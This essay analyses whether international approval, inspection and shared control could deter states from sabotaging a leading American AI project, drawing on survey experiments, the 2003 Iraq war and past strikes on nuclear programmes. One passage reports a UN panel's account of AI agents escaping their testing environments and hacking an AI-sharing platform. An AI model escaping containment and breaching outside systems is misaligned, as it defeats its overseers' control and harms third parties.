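The project could also frighten outsiders more than an ordinary American one would. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project has a decisive lead and can slow down at dangerous moments. That is a sensible aim if accidents are the main concern, but shared control would have to reassure rivals outside the project enough to offset the threat of the bigger lead.

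### Reassurance, protection and threats

An owner has other ways to prevent an attack besides mandates, inspection and shared control. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, groups the options into three strategies in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues. "Protect and preempt" means hardening, hiding and dispersing the project so that an attack looks likely to fail, or disabling the attacker's weapons first. "Threaten and respond" means promising retaliation. "Reassure and reward" means making restraint more attractive to the rival than attacking. In the attack rule, protection lowers *s*, threats raise *C*, and reassurance lowers *q*.

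Protection is expensive, and the owner pays for it whether or not an attack comes. An attacker can still pick whichever part of a large AI industry is exposed. Threats cost less, but they are hard to believe when the attack is small and may be useless when nobody can prove who attacked. Mueller thinks reassurance would work better on other countries than on China in the near term. Reputations change slowly, and Chinese officials who already suspect American motives will find evidence for their suspicions. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

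These strategies can undermine one another, because an owner cannot make its project as safe as possible from attack and also leave it exposed to reassure its rivals. Suppose the American company moves its work to secret underground sites, which halves the attack's chance of success to 0.3. If the secrecy also raises the rival's belief from 0.3 to 0.45, an attack averts 13.5, which is less than before but still slightly more than the rival would lose by attacking a project with a mandate. Backup power supplies, spare capacity and better tools for tracing cyberattacks avoid this problem because they don't require secrecy. They also threaten nobody, and Mueller considers such measures especially attractive.

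Mueller also suggests that a multinational project could reassure Beijing without including China, if Chinese leaders thought that America's allies would restrain Washington. That is the strongest argument for something like Intelsat for AGI, but it depends on whether Beijing sees Japan, South Korea and Britain as a check on Washington or as part of the threat.

### How a mandate might get inspectors in

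An institutionalist could accept nearly all of this and still defend the mandate as something to offer in exchange for inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 worked partly in this way. It left states without nuclear weapons free to enrich uranium and produce plutonium for peaceful purposes, as long as they let the IAEA inspect their activities. Most countries accepted these terms.

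In 1967, West German officials feared a Soviet attack, but they also worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They accepted inspection anyway. Vaynman and Volpe report from the diplomatic record that the officials recognized inspection would let Moscow see that they weren't building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack. But the superpowers were also pressing countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. And because nuclear plants are a niche technology, an AI company would have more to lose from an inspection.

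A mandate cannot create the will to negotiate. Perry World House points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully design its enforcement, and doubts that they currently are. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a smaller first step, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but thinks the promises could provide a base for further steps. A mandate could serve the same purpose if it began with modest access and required more as the project grew.

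A mandate and an inspection can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In the running example, inspectors working without a mandate had to catch about 56 per cent of dangerous projects to prevent an attack. With the mandate's extra cost of 3, they need to catch only about 39 per cent, so the owner can keep more of its secrets. But if the inspectors' visits raise an attack's chance of success to 80 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 57 per cent, which cancels the mandate's benefit.

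## Does international approval change what publics and governments support?

In the examples so far, a mandate lowers a rival's payoff from attacking by 3, but that figure is an assumption. Nobody has measured the political damage a government would suffer for attacking an approved AI project, but political scientists have measured how much international approval changes people's support for a government that uses force or backs down. Most of their evidence comes from Americans and concerns the Security Council.

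### Presidential popularity and the Security Council

American presidents often become more popular when their country enters a military confrontation, a pattern political scientists call the rally effect. Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect*, tested whether the rally is bigger when the Security Council supports the use of force. They examined rallies during all militarized interstate disputes (confrontations in which states threaten, display or use force) between 1945 and 2001. After controlling for other influences, they found that the Council's support added up to 9 points to the president's approval rating. Other UN actions and the actions of regional security organizations had no significant effect.

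Nine points is the top of their range, and it probably depends on few cases, since the Council seldom agreed on enforcement during the Cold War. Presidents may also find it easiest to get approval for wars that would have been popular anyway, such as one to reverse an invasion. Statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, note that scholars still disagree about whether the rally effect is real and when it is strongest.

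The two American wars against Iraq allow a rough comparison. In Gallup's polls, approval of George H. W. Bush rose 18 points, from 64 to 82 per cent, when the Gulf War began in January 1991 with the UN Security Council's authorization. Approval of George W. Bush rose 13 points, from 58 to 71 per cent, when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 without it. The 5-point difference is consistent with authorization increasing public support, but the wars differed in many other ways, and the president's approval rose even without authorization.

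### Experiments on approval and legality

A survey experiment avoids the problem of presidents choosing which wars to take to the UN Security Council. Researchers describe an imaginary crisis and tell a random half of the respondents that the Council has approved the use of force. Any difference in support between the halves, beyond sampling error, must then come from the approval. Using survey experiments, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found in *How Does the UN Security Council Influence Public Opinion?* (2012) that Americans were more willing to support military action the Council had endorsed.

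International approval sways some people more than others. Joseph Grieco and three colleagues argue in *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011) that people use an institution's endorsement to check the president's judgement. It therefore most influences those who lack confidence in the president but value American membership in the institution. The equivalent group in China would be citizens who doubt their leaders' judgement and think well of the body that approved the American project. Such people exist, but they have much less power over their government than American swing voters do.

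The effect of approval also depends on what people believe about the body that gives it, which is the subject of Chapman (2009), *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a proposed war is wise. A council that usually opposes the voter's country might approve 30 per cent of wise wars and 3 per cent of foolish ones. Its approval would raise the voter's estimate of that chance to 91 per cent, while its refusal would lower it only to 42 per cent, because the voter expected a refusal. A friendly council might approve 97 per cent of wise wars and 70 per cent of foolish ones. Its approval would raise the estimate only to 58 per cent, but its refusal would lower it to 9 per cent.

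By the same reasoning, approval of an American AI project would impress the Chinese public most if it came from a body the public expected to be hard on Washington. Chapman also describes how governments that feel constrained by public opinion may change their policies to win authorization. An American government worried about its own voters might therefore accept inspectors to get authorization, even if it did not care what Beijing thought.

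In *Social Cues*, Jonathan Chu (2025) argues that institutions confer legitimacy by pressing people to conform to a group they belong to and by easing worries about their country's image and standing. For humanitarian wars, that group is the community of liberal democracies, and NATO can speak for it. Researchers had mostly attributed the effect of approval to legality, shared burdens or the involvement of regional bodies, according to a summary by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025), where Chu teaches.

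Chu's emphasis on NATO fits poorly with Chapman and Reiter's finding that regional organizations do not affect the rally in presidential approval. Both may be right, because presidential approval is a crude measure and Chu studies humanitarian wars in particular. But if Chu is right, the same mandate could have a real effect in Britain or Japan and almost none in China. It would then work mainly by making third countries more willing to condemn an attack.

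These studies all concern approval for the state that wants to use force. Evidence on disapproval is closer to the case of a rival attacking a licensed project, because the attacker's citizens would hear that their government had broken international rules. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace tested such criticism in *International Law, Military Effectiveness, and Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), a survey experiment that presented Americans with different arguments about drone strikes from different sources. Criticism based on international law reduced support for the strikes and had more influence than claims about how well they worked.

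This result is encouraging for institutionalists because people cared whether the strikes were legal even though the strikes were meant to protect Americans from terrorists. Yet the American government kept using drones for years despite such criticism. The public also knew about the strikes, whereas citizens would have nothing to disapprove of if no government admitted to a cyberattack.

Public opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a few officials would decide whether to sabotage an AI project, probably in secret. Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* that researchers have paid little attention to the people who make foreign policy or shape the debate about it. Officials know more than voters and have less need to use a mandate as a shortcut for judging a policy, so it might change their own views less. They would still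 take it into account if they expected voters, allies or colleagues to care.

### Standing down in front of the Chinese and Japanese publics

A mandate could also give a rival's leaders an excuse to abandon a public threat. The best evidence on this is a survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict with Japan, which Quek and Johnston ran in China in 2015 and reported in *Can China Back Down?* (2017). They compared approval of a leader who simply made concessions with approval of one who did so in one of five ways: by using economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, citing the harm that conflict would do to the country's development, accepting UN mediation, or giving way to American military threats.

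Accepting UN mediation raised approval above the baseline, and so did the sanctions, the appeal to peaceful identity and the argument about development. Giving way to American threats lowered it, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that American attempts to force China to back down could make it even harder for its leaders to do so. An American government that won a mandate for its AI project and then threatened to retaliate against any attack might therefore spoil the excuse that the mandate had given Beijing.

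Authorization differs from mediation, however. A mediator helps both sides reach a settlement, so a Chinese leader who accepts mediation can claim to have brought the other side into negotiations. A body that authorizes an American project has decided in America's favour, and if it did so over China's objections, a Chinese leader who then stood down would seem to have lost a case. The experiment's result probably applies better to a mandate that China helped to negotiate, with conditions that its leaders could present as concessions from Washington.

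Other evidence suggests the Chinese public is fairly open to UN involvement. The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) describes a 2013 survey about China's maritime disputes in five Chinese cities. Just over 61 per cent accepted UN arbitration, while 41 per cent accepted sending troops over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. But more than 80 per cent wanted their government to publicize China's position more widely, so some may have favoured arbitration because they expected to win. In 2016, when an international tribunal ruled against China in its dispute with the Philippines, the Chinese government rejected the ruling.

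Japanese experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. Nguyen Cao (2025), in *To war or not to war*, surveyed 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021. They read that China had occupied part of the Senkaku Islands and that the Japanese government had taken a tough stance and then backed down. One randomly assigned group read no reason for the retreat, and five others each read a different reason.

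| Reason the government gave for backing down | Change in approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It would take China to an international court | +21 |
| Retaking the territory would cost many lives | +17 |
| China was threatening war | +15 |
| It was asking the UN to mediate | +14 |
| China was threatening economic sanctions | +1 |

UN mediation raised approval of backing down to 35 per cent, from 21 per cent when no reason was given. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 318 people, and the true effect of mediation could plausibly be between 7 and 21 percentage points. Mediation clearly had an effect, but the survey cannot reliably rank it against the other successful reasons. Nguyen Cao singles out the court and the UN as the most effective, though casualties and the threat of war raised approval slightly more than the UN did.

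A leader who wants to back down has several good excuses, and an international body provides only one. Chinese leaders could call off an attack on an AI project by explaining that it might start a nuclear war. A mandate would help them most if they didn't want to admit they were afraid. The court's popularity is also partly specific to this dispute, because suing China is a way of fighting back, and Nguyen Cao thinks Japanese respondents believed they had the stronger legal case.

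Nguyen Cao compares these results with a Japanese experiment by Shoko Kohama, Kai Quek and Atsushi Tago, published in 2024, in which China flew drones over the disputed area but took no territory. About 45 per cent approved of backing down without a reason, and about 60 per cent did when the UN mediated. When the crisis was more serious, far fewer people approved of backing down, but mediation raised approval by almost the same amount. These were separate surveys with different wording, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If it isn't, UN involvement can still help when the stakes are somewhat higher, although losing an uninhabited island is minor compared with losing one's independence.

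The Chinese public may also care less about economic punishment than the coordination argument assumes. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports two survey experiments in China, with 4,008 respondents in June 2022 and 3,193 in June 2023. The Russian invasion modestly increased support for using force, including against Taiwan. Western military countermeasures reduced support for an outright invasion, but economic ones barely did. China's leaders would still have to deal with the economic effects of sanctions, but they might not face much public anger for provoking them.

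### What the United States paid for invading Iraq

Opinion matters here only if it changes what governments do. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a useful test because a great power sought the Security Council's approval for a preventive war, failed to get it and attacked anyway.

In November 2002 the UN Security Council voted 15–0 for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought another resolution to authorize war. Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister, badly wanted one because much of his Labour Party opposed the invasion. The three governments gave up on 17 March 2003, still short of the nine votes they needed and facing a promised French veto. The next day, 139 Labour members of parliament rebelled, but Blair still won the vote for war. The invasion began on 20 March, and American troops took Baghdad within three weeks.

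Acting without approval did hurt the war effort. The United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and offered billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, with 19 abstentions, three votes short of the required majority. Turkey's constitution ties such decisions to legitimacy under international law, and opponents stressed the lack of a Council mandate. The vote was so close that a clear resolution might well have changed the result. But the Turkish public overwhelmingly opposed the war, and the government was also worried about the Kurds in northern Iraq.

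After the invasion of Iraq, the United States asked India for a division of about 17,000 soldiers to help with the occupation. India declined in July 2003 and said it could consider sending troops if there were an explicit UN mandate. The UN Security Council authorized a multinational force that October, but India still sent no troops. The lack of a mandate may have been a real obstacle in July, with other obstacles replacing it by October, when the occupation looked more dangerous. India may also have cited the mandate as a polite way to refuse.

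Foreign governments gave $54 billion for the 1991 Gulf War, which covered most of what it cost the United States. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, donors other than the United States pledged roughly $13 billion at a conference in Madrid, largely as loans and for reconstruction. The Congressional Research Service put American spending on the war at about $800 billion by 2011. Most of the gap comes from the length of the occupation, which approval would not necessarily have shortened. Still, more governments would probably have shared the cost if the Security Council had backed the war from the start.

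In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Germans with a favourable view of the United States also fell, from about 60 per cent in 2002 to 45 per cent in mid-2003. Some of the decline reflected dislike of Bush and of the war itself, which a UN resolution might not have removed.

Other states did not punish the United States in any organized way, and no major economy imposed sanctions on it. Germany opposed the war but let American forces keep using German airspace and their bases in the country. In May 2003 the Council recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers and lifted the old sanctions on Iraq, with France, Germany and Russia voting in favour. Voeten's account predicts that governments will use the Council's decision to coordinate resistance to American power, but in this case they mostly coordinated on declining to help.

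When other governments refuse to help, they hinder an invader much more than a saboteur. In 2003 the United States needed bases, money and soldiers from other countries because it meant to occupy Iraq for years. A state that wrecked a data centre could finish in a night and would need none of this help. To deter it, other governments would have to impose a penalty, which they did not do to the United States in 2003.

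Governments might be bolder against a different attacker. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others quickly imposed severe sanctions, even though Russia had vetoed a Security Council resolution. This suggests that governments can coordinate without a formal decision when the violation is obvious and they already distrust the state responsible, and that a mandate would add little in such cases.

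### An experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to test whether people become less willing to attack a target because an international body has approved it, and none appears to cover strikes on AI facilities. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) studies how the consent of a country's population affects American support for intervening there. It uses a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge scenarios that differ in several features at once. Its findings challenge the common view that ordinary Americans are "prudent, not principled, about war". But the study concerns consent to an intervention, whereas a mandate for an AI project would be a reason not to attack it.

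An experiment could adapt the opening case. Respondents in China, the United States and several third countries would read that a foreign power was about a year from finishing an AI system that might give it a large military lead. They would be randomly assigned to read that an international body had approved the project, that the body had refused to approve it, or that nobody had applied for approval. The researchers would also vary whether inspectors had visited, whether the proposed attack on the project was a missile strike or a cyberattack, and whether experts thought the danger was losing a war over distant territory or losing national independence.

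The choice of questions would matter most, because asking only whether respondents supported an attack would not show why approval had changed the answer. Researchers would also need to ask how dangerous respondents thought the project was, which corresponds to *q*, and how strongly they expected other countries to react, which is part of *C*. They should ask respondents in third countries whether they would accept higher prices to punish the attacker. They should also tell some respondents that their leaders had publicly threatened the project and then stood down, to measure *B*, the cost of backing down.

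The experiment would need roughly 1,570 people in each of two groups to detect a 5-point change in support from an even split. To test whether a mandate's effect is 5 points smaller when survival is at stake, it would need four groups of about 3,140, or more than 12,500 people in each country. Researchers should also give a version to former officials and military officers, even if they could recruit only a few hundred. None of these participants would feel the fear of a real crisis, so the results would probably overstate a mandate's effect when the danger is extreme.

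### What a few points of approval could change

Until someone runs that experiment, we can only roughly estimate the decision rule's inputs from existing results. Suppose that attacking an approved project would make a Chinese leader 9 points less popular, the most that Chapman and Reiter found a president could gain from the Council's support. This assumption is already speculative because it treats an American gain as a Chinese loss. Suppose also that the leader considers a ten-point loss in popularity one-hundredth as bad as national ruin, or 1 on the earlier scale. The mandate then raises the penalty for attacking from 10 to 10.9.

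That is much less than the 3 assumed before. The rival with a *q* of 0.2 expected to avert a loss of 12 by attacking. The mandate restrained it in the opening example, but it attacks when the loss from attacking is only 10.9. A mandate would change the decision only for a rival whose *q* was between 0.167 and 0.182. It would restrain the rival at 0.2 only if that rival's leader considered nine points of popularity worth more than 2 per cent of the country's survival. Some leaders might, particularly if they feared losing power, but it would be unwise to rely on this. Sanctions could add much more to the loss from attacking than reduced popularity does, though the case of Iraq gives little reason to expect them automatically.

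The findings on backing down are more promising. Take the calm rival whose leaders attacked only to save face, because an expected loss of 6 and an embarrassment of 5 together exceeded the cost of attacking, which was 10. Suppose their embarrassment is proportional to the share of the public that does not approve of backing down. In Nguyen Cao's survey, UN mediation cut that share from 79 to 65 per cent. That would reduce the embarrassment from 5 to 4.1 and the total to 10.1, still just enough for them to attack. In the milder drone crisis, mediation cut the share from 55 to 40 per cent, which would reduce the total to 9.6, and they would hold back.

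Effects as large as those researchers have measured could therefore matter for leaders who have little to fear from the project and mainly want to save face. They would not matter for the more frightened rival in the first example, whose expected loss of 18 is more than what it would lose by attacking, even if standing down is painless. If ruin is a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, even the calm rival expects an attack to avert a loss of 60. International approval would be most likely to make a difference early on, while governments were still arguing in public over a project that neither side thought was close to success.

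## Whose approval would count in Washington and Beijing?

International approval of an American AI project would affect a Chinese leader's decision about whether to attack it very differently depending on who voted for the project. The votes might come from America's allies alone, from a broad majority that outvoted China, or from a body in which China itself voted yes. At the end of 2026, Washington and Beijing disagree about whether any international body should have the authority to give such approval.

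### Allies, a majority and the rival itself

When Britain or Japan votes on an American project, its government asks whether the project endangers its own country. A system that let Washington dominate China might not endanger either ally, so their approval gives Beijing little evidence about the danger it fears most. Approval is somewhat better evidence about accidents if the allies examined the project closely before voting, since a system that escaped its makers would threaten London as much as Beijing. It also does little more to deter an attack, because these countries would probably side with Washington anyway. Forethought accepts a similar trade-off in its plan for Intelsat for AGI, rating a project run by allies as more feasible than a UN-led one but less legitimate and less likely to include China.

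A broad majority would include governments independent of Washington. As Thompson's argument about diverse membership suggests, their approval would be more informative to the public, and it could help third states coordinate their response. But China would have lost a public vote. Its leaders would have more to lose by attacking, *C*, but if they had sworn during the debate to stop the project, they would also have more to lose by backing down, *B*.

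If China votes yes, everyone else gets evidence that its leaders find the project tolerable, though those leaders learn nothing new about it. Washington might then spend less on hiding the project and hardening it against attack. A later Chinese attack would contradict China's stated position, and other governments and any officials in Beijing who opposed the attack would point this out. The vote is imperfect evidence, because a government might vote yes just to get inspectors inside, or abstain to keep its options open.

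The table gives illustrative numbers for these differences, again for an attack with a 60 per cent chance of averting a loss of 100. Under its assumptions, a rival that attacks loses an extra 1 if allies have approved the project and an extra 3 if a majority has. A rival that voted yes loses a further 2 by going back on its word.

| Who has approved the project | Cost of attacking | Cost of backing down | Rival attacks if its belief exceeds |
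|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 0.167 |
| The owner's allies | 11 | 0 | 0.183 |
| A majority, over the rival's mild objection | 13 | 0 | 0.217 |
| A majority, after the rival vowed to stop the project | 13 | 2 | 0.183 |
| A broad body, with the rival voting yes | 15 | 0 | 0.250 |

On these numbers, a majority that provokes a furious public objection protects the project no better than the allies alone would.

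A vote in favor from the rival itself would protect the project best, but a government is unlikely to vote for a project it would rather attack. Of the three rivals in the first set of examples, the two with reason to attack a project without a mandate would presumably vote no. The third, the calmest, might vote yes, but it would have left the project alone even without a mandate.

A yes vote from a calm rival could still be useful later, because fears change. In the example of an inspection that went out of date at 2 per cent a month, the rival reached the point of attack in just under five months without a mandate, but would have taken almost ten if it had voted yes. Diplomats or inspectors could make good use of the extra time.

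Washington could also ask for approval early, before anyone knows whose project will be ahead. Governments have more reason to make a licensing rule fair when they might end up on either side of it. But early consent is easier to disown. Arms-control treaties commonly let a party leave at short notice if its supreme interests are at stake, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

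### What the UN could offer

China can veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council could give an American project a binding mandate only if China voted for it or abstained. The General Assembly has no veto and could outvote either superpower, but on a matter like this it could only make recommendations.

Other governments also have a low opinion of the Council, at least in public. Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, studied seven General Assembly debates on the Council's annual reports between 1991 and 2009. Of 1,531 statements evaluating the Council's respect for its legal mandate, its procedures or its performance, 73 per cent were negative. The positive share rose from 22 per cent in 1991 to 36 per cent in 2003, fell to 19 per cent in 2006 and was 23 per cent in 2009.

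Binder and Heupel conclude that the Council has a legitimacy deficit but keeps a "rudimentary degree of legitimacy". They acknowledge that their method probably makes the Council look less legitimate than it is, because governments are more likely to use these debates to complain than to praise. On average, only 43 states took part in each debate, though 117 spoke at least once. The data end well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

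The content of the complaints may matter more than their number. Governments objected mainly to procedure, namely secrecy, the exclusion of most states from decisions and the dominance of the great powers. They said little about whether the Council had exceeded its legal powers. Democracies, members of the OECD (mostly rich countries) and states with a seat on the Council were less critical than others. A Council mandate for an American AI project would therefore probably carry least weight with poorer countries outside the Council. Washington would need many of those countries if it wanted most of the world to punish an attack on the project, and a mandate the superpowers had settled between themselves would be the kind of decision those countries complain about.

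Voeten's coordination argument doesn't require governments to admire the Council, so it can still hold against some of this criticism. But Binder and Heupel think their results suggest that states do not fully accept the Council as a pact among elites that sets limits for everyone else.

The UN's two new AI institutions could offer neither kind of mandate. Under their founding resolution, the forty-member scientific panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing any. The panel covers only non-military matters, which leaves out much of what a rival would fear. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss such findings, and it can't license or inspect a project or order one to stop.

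The panel could still influence a rival's beliefs. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel published a detailed account in September 2026 of how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A finding like that gives other governments a reason to think an accident is more likely, whatever the company's own government says. Favourable findings might make them think it less likely, if the panel ever had enough access to make such findings.

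A majority in these institutions has already overruled a superpower on a small matter. The resolution passed by consensus, but in February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel went ahead, and Washington continued to reject international control of AI.

### Why Washington refuses

The United States has consistently opposed global governance of AI since 2025. At a Security Council debate that September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, "totally" rejected efforts by international organizations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*). In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump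 rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

American officials justify this largely by arguing that regulation might hold AI back. Trump said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", and that the Justice Department would watch AI closely. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, who urged governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and to work through partnerships among free-market economies. Kratsios told the Council that nothing justified pausing the technology or constraining it with new global structures, and that countries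 should build their own ability to understand and use it (Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, 2026).

There is a strategic argument for the same policy. The United States is in the lead, so it has the most to lose from slow licensing, and China, its main competitor, would have a say in any UN body it was willing to join. A Chinese delegate could delay an American training run by asking for one more technical review, and it would be hard to tell whether the request was sincere. American voters also cannot remove an international official who makes a bad decision about an American company.

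But the refusal makes it harder for an American project to use a mandate as protection. A government that denies the UN any right to forbid AI projects can't easily claim that UN approval should protect its own. The refusal would also weaken a mandate for a Chinese project. If the General Assembly passed such a mandate over American objections, Washington would break no commitment by ignoring it, and American leaders have already prepared the public to see such votes as illegitimate. The mandate could then restrain the United States only through other countries' reactions, which were mild after the invasion of Iraq.

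### What Beijing supports

China has taken nearly the opposite position in public. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The organization's stated purposes were cooperation, common rules and wider access for developing countries, and the proposal did not give it power to license or forbid particular projects. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China was still not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

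Chinese officials object to groups that leave China out. In November 2026, when a reporter asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive "small circles" (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Beijing would presumably say the same about a mandate from America's allies.

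There are good reasons for this position too. China is subject to American restrictions on advanced chips, and it would have more influence in a universal body than in one that Washington organized. Many developing countries also want a say in a technology that a few companies control. But China risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States is certain to block it. It hasn't had to say whether it would admit inspectors to its own laboratories, or accept a UN decision that allowed an American project to proceed but not a Chinese one.

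### Rulings they did not like

Both countries' records suggest that their response to an unwelcome decision depends mostly on the stakes. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States, which had already withdrawn from the case, paid no compensation and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China likewise refused to take part in the South China Sea case that it lost to the Philippines in 2016, and it kept patrolling the disputed waters.

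The United States and China have both backed down after losing trade cases at the World Trade Organization. In 2003, President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the organization ruled against them and the European Union prepared to retaliate. China dropped its export quotas on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, after losing a case in 2014. But in 2025 China imposed new controls on rare earths in response to American tariffs, as Wu (2026) notes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

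Even a government's own vote may not bind it for long. The United States voted in 2015 for the Council resolution endorsing the Iran nuclear deal, then left the deal three years later under a new president who had opposed it from the start. This suggests that the extra 2 in the table for breaking one's word may be too high for a government that has changed hands, although leaving an agreement is much less drastic than bombing what it permits. In China, where leadership changes are rarer, the same leader might have to explain both the vote and the attack.

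An AI project that threatened national survival would resemble the security cases much more than the trade ones, and the stakes would be higher than in any of them. Neither government's record gives much reason to think it would defer to a vote it had lost.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments have been more willing to make agreements with each other. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they announced new channels for dialogue, though DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described their promise as uncertain. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"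 dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The two sides published different names for the dialogue. The White House said both had agreed to say "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it an "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless here, but a mandate would depend on much more contentious definitions, such as what counts as a new training run or a military use.

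Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

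At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent's account that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would also do little about the fear behind preventive sabotage. An AI system could design decisive weapons and leave every order to fire them to a human general, and the other side would be just as badly off.

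In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction between the restrictions and the agreement on human involvement, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He also called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington will discuss how to use AI safely but not how large a lead it intends to build.

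None of these agreements authorizes a particular project. But each government consented to them and would be breaking its own word if it violated one, which makes them a stronger commitment than a General Assembly vote could provide. The exchange on testing is probably the most promising part for this purpose. If the two governments moved from sharing methods to sharing results for named models, each would have some evidence about the other's most advanced work and might then agree to leave certain projects alone. The UN could endorse such an agreement afterwards, making it easier for third states to defend, although many of them would resent being left out of it.

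## Has legal standing protected nuclear programmes from attack?

The closest precedents for a rival's decision about whether to threaten an approved AI project are governments' decisions about whether to attack foreign nuclear programmes. Some of those programmes had legal standing, because the states running them belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. The comparison is imperfect because the treaty covers a class of activity instead of one named project, and inspectors can recognize bomb material far more easily than a dangerous AI model. But rivals have much the same fear in both cases, because a nuclear plant can serve peaceful purposes for years and then help its owner build a bomb.

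### What attackers responded to

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. A state seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official approved a strike that never happened, argued for one in private, or asked another government to help.

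Fuhrmann and Kreps tested whether states' decisions about attacking nuclear programmes depended more on the threat a programme posed or on the risks of attacking it, and the measures of threat predicted those decisions better. States were more likely to attack or plan an attack if they had fought the target before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter them, and concern about international condemnation had no visible effect. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

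In terms of the attack rule, the rival's fear of ruin (*q* and *L*) predicted its behaviour, and the cost of attacking (*C*) did not. This counts against the institutionalist case, but the data may hide some of the restraint that condemnation produces. If leaders cancelled a plan because they feared condemnation, it still counts as serious consideration, so a test that combines plans with attacks treats it the same as a raid.

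Fear of international condemnation seems to have helped stop at least one planned attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts that the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. One reason was officials' fear that "the international community would condemn us". In 2007, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Bush declined. He thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September.

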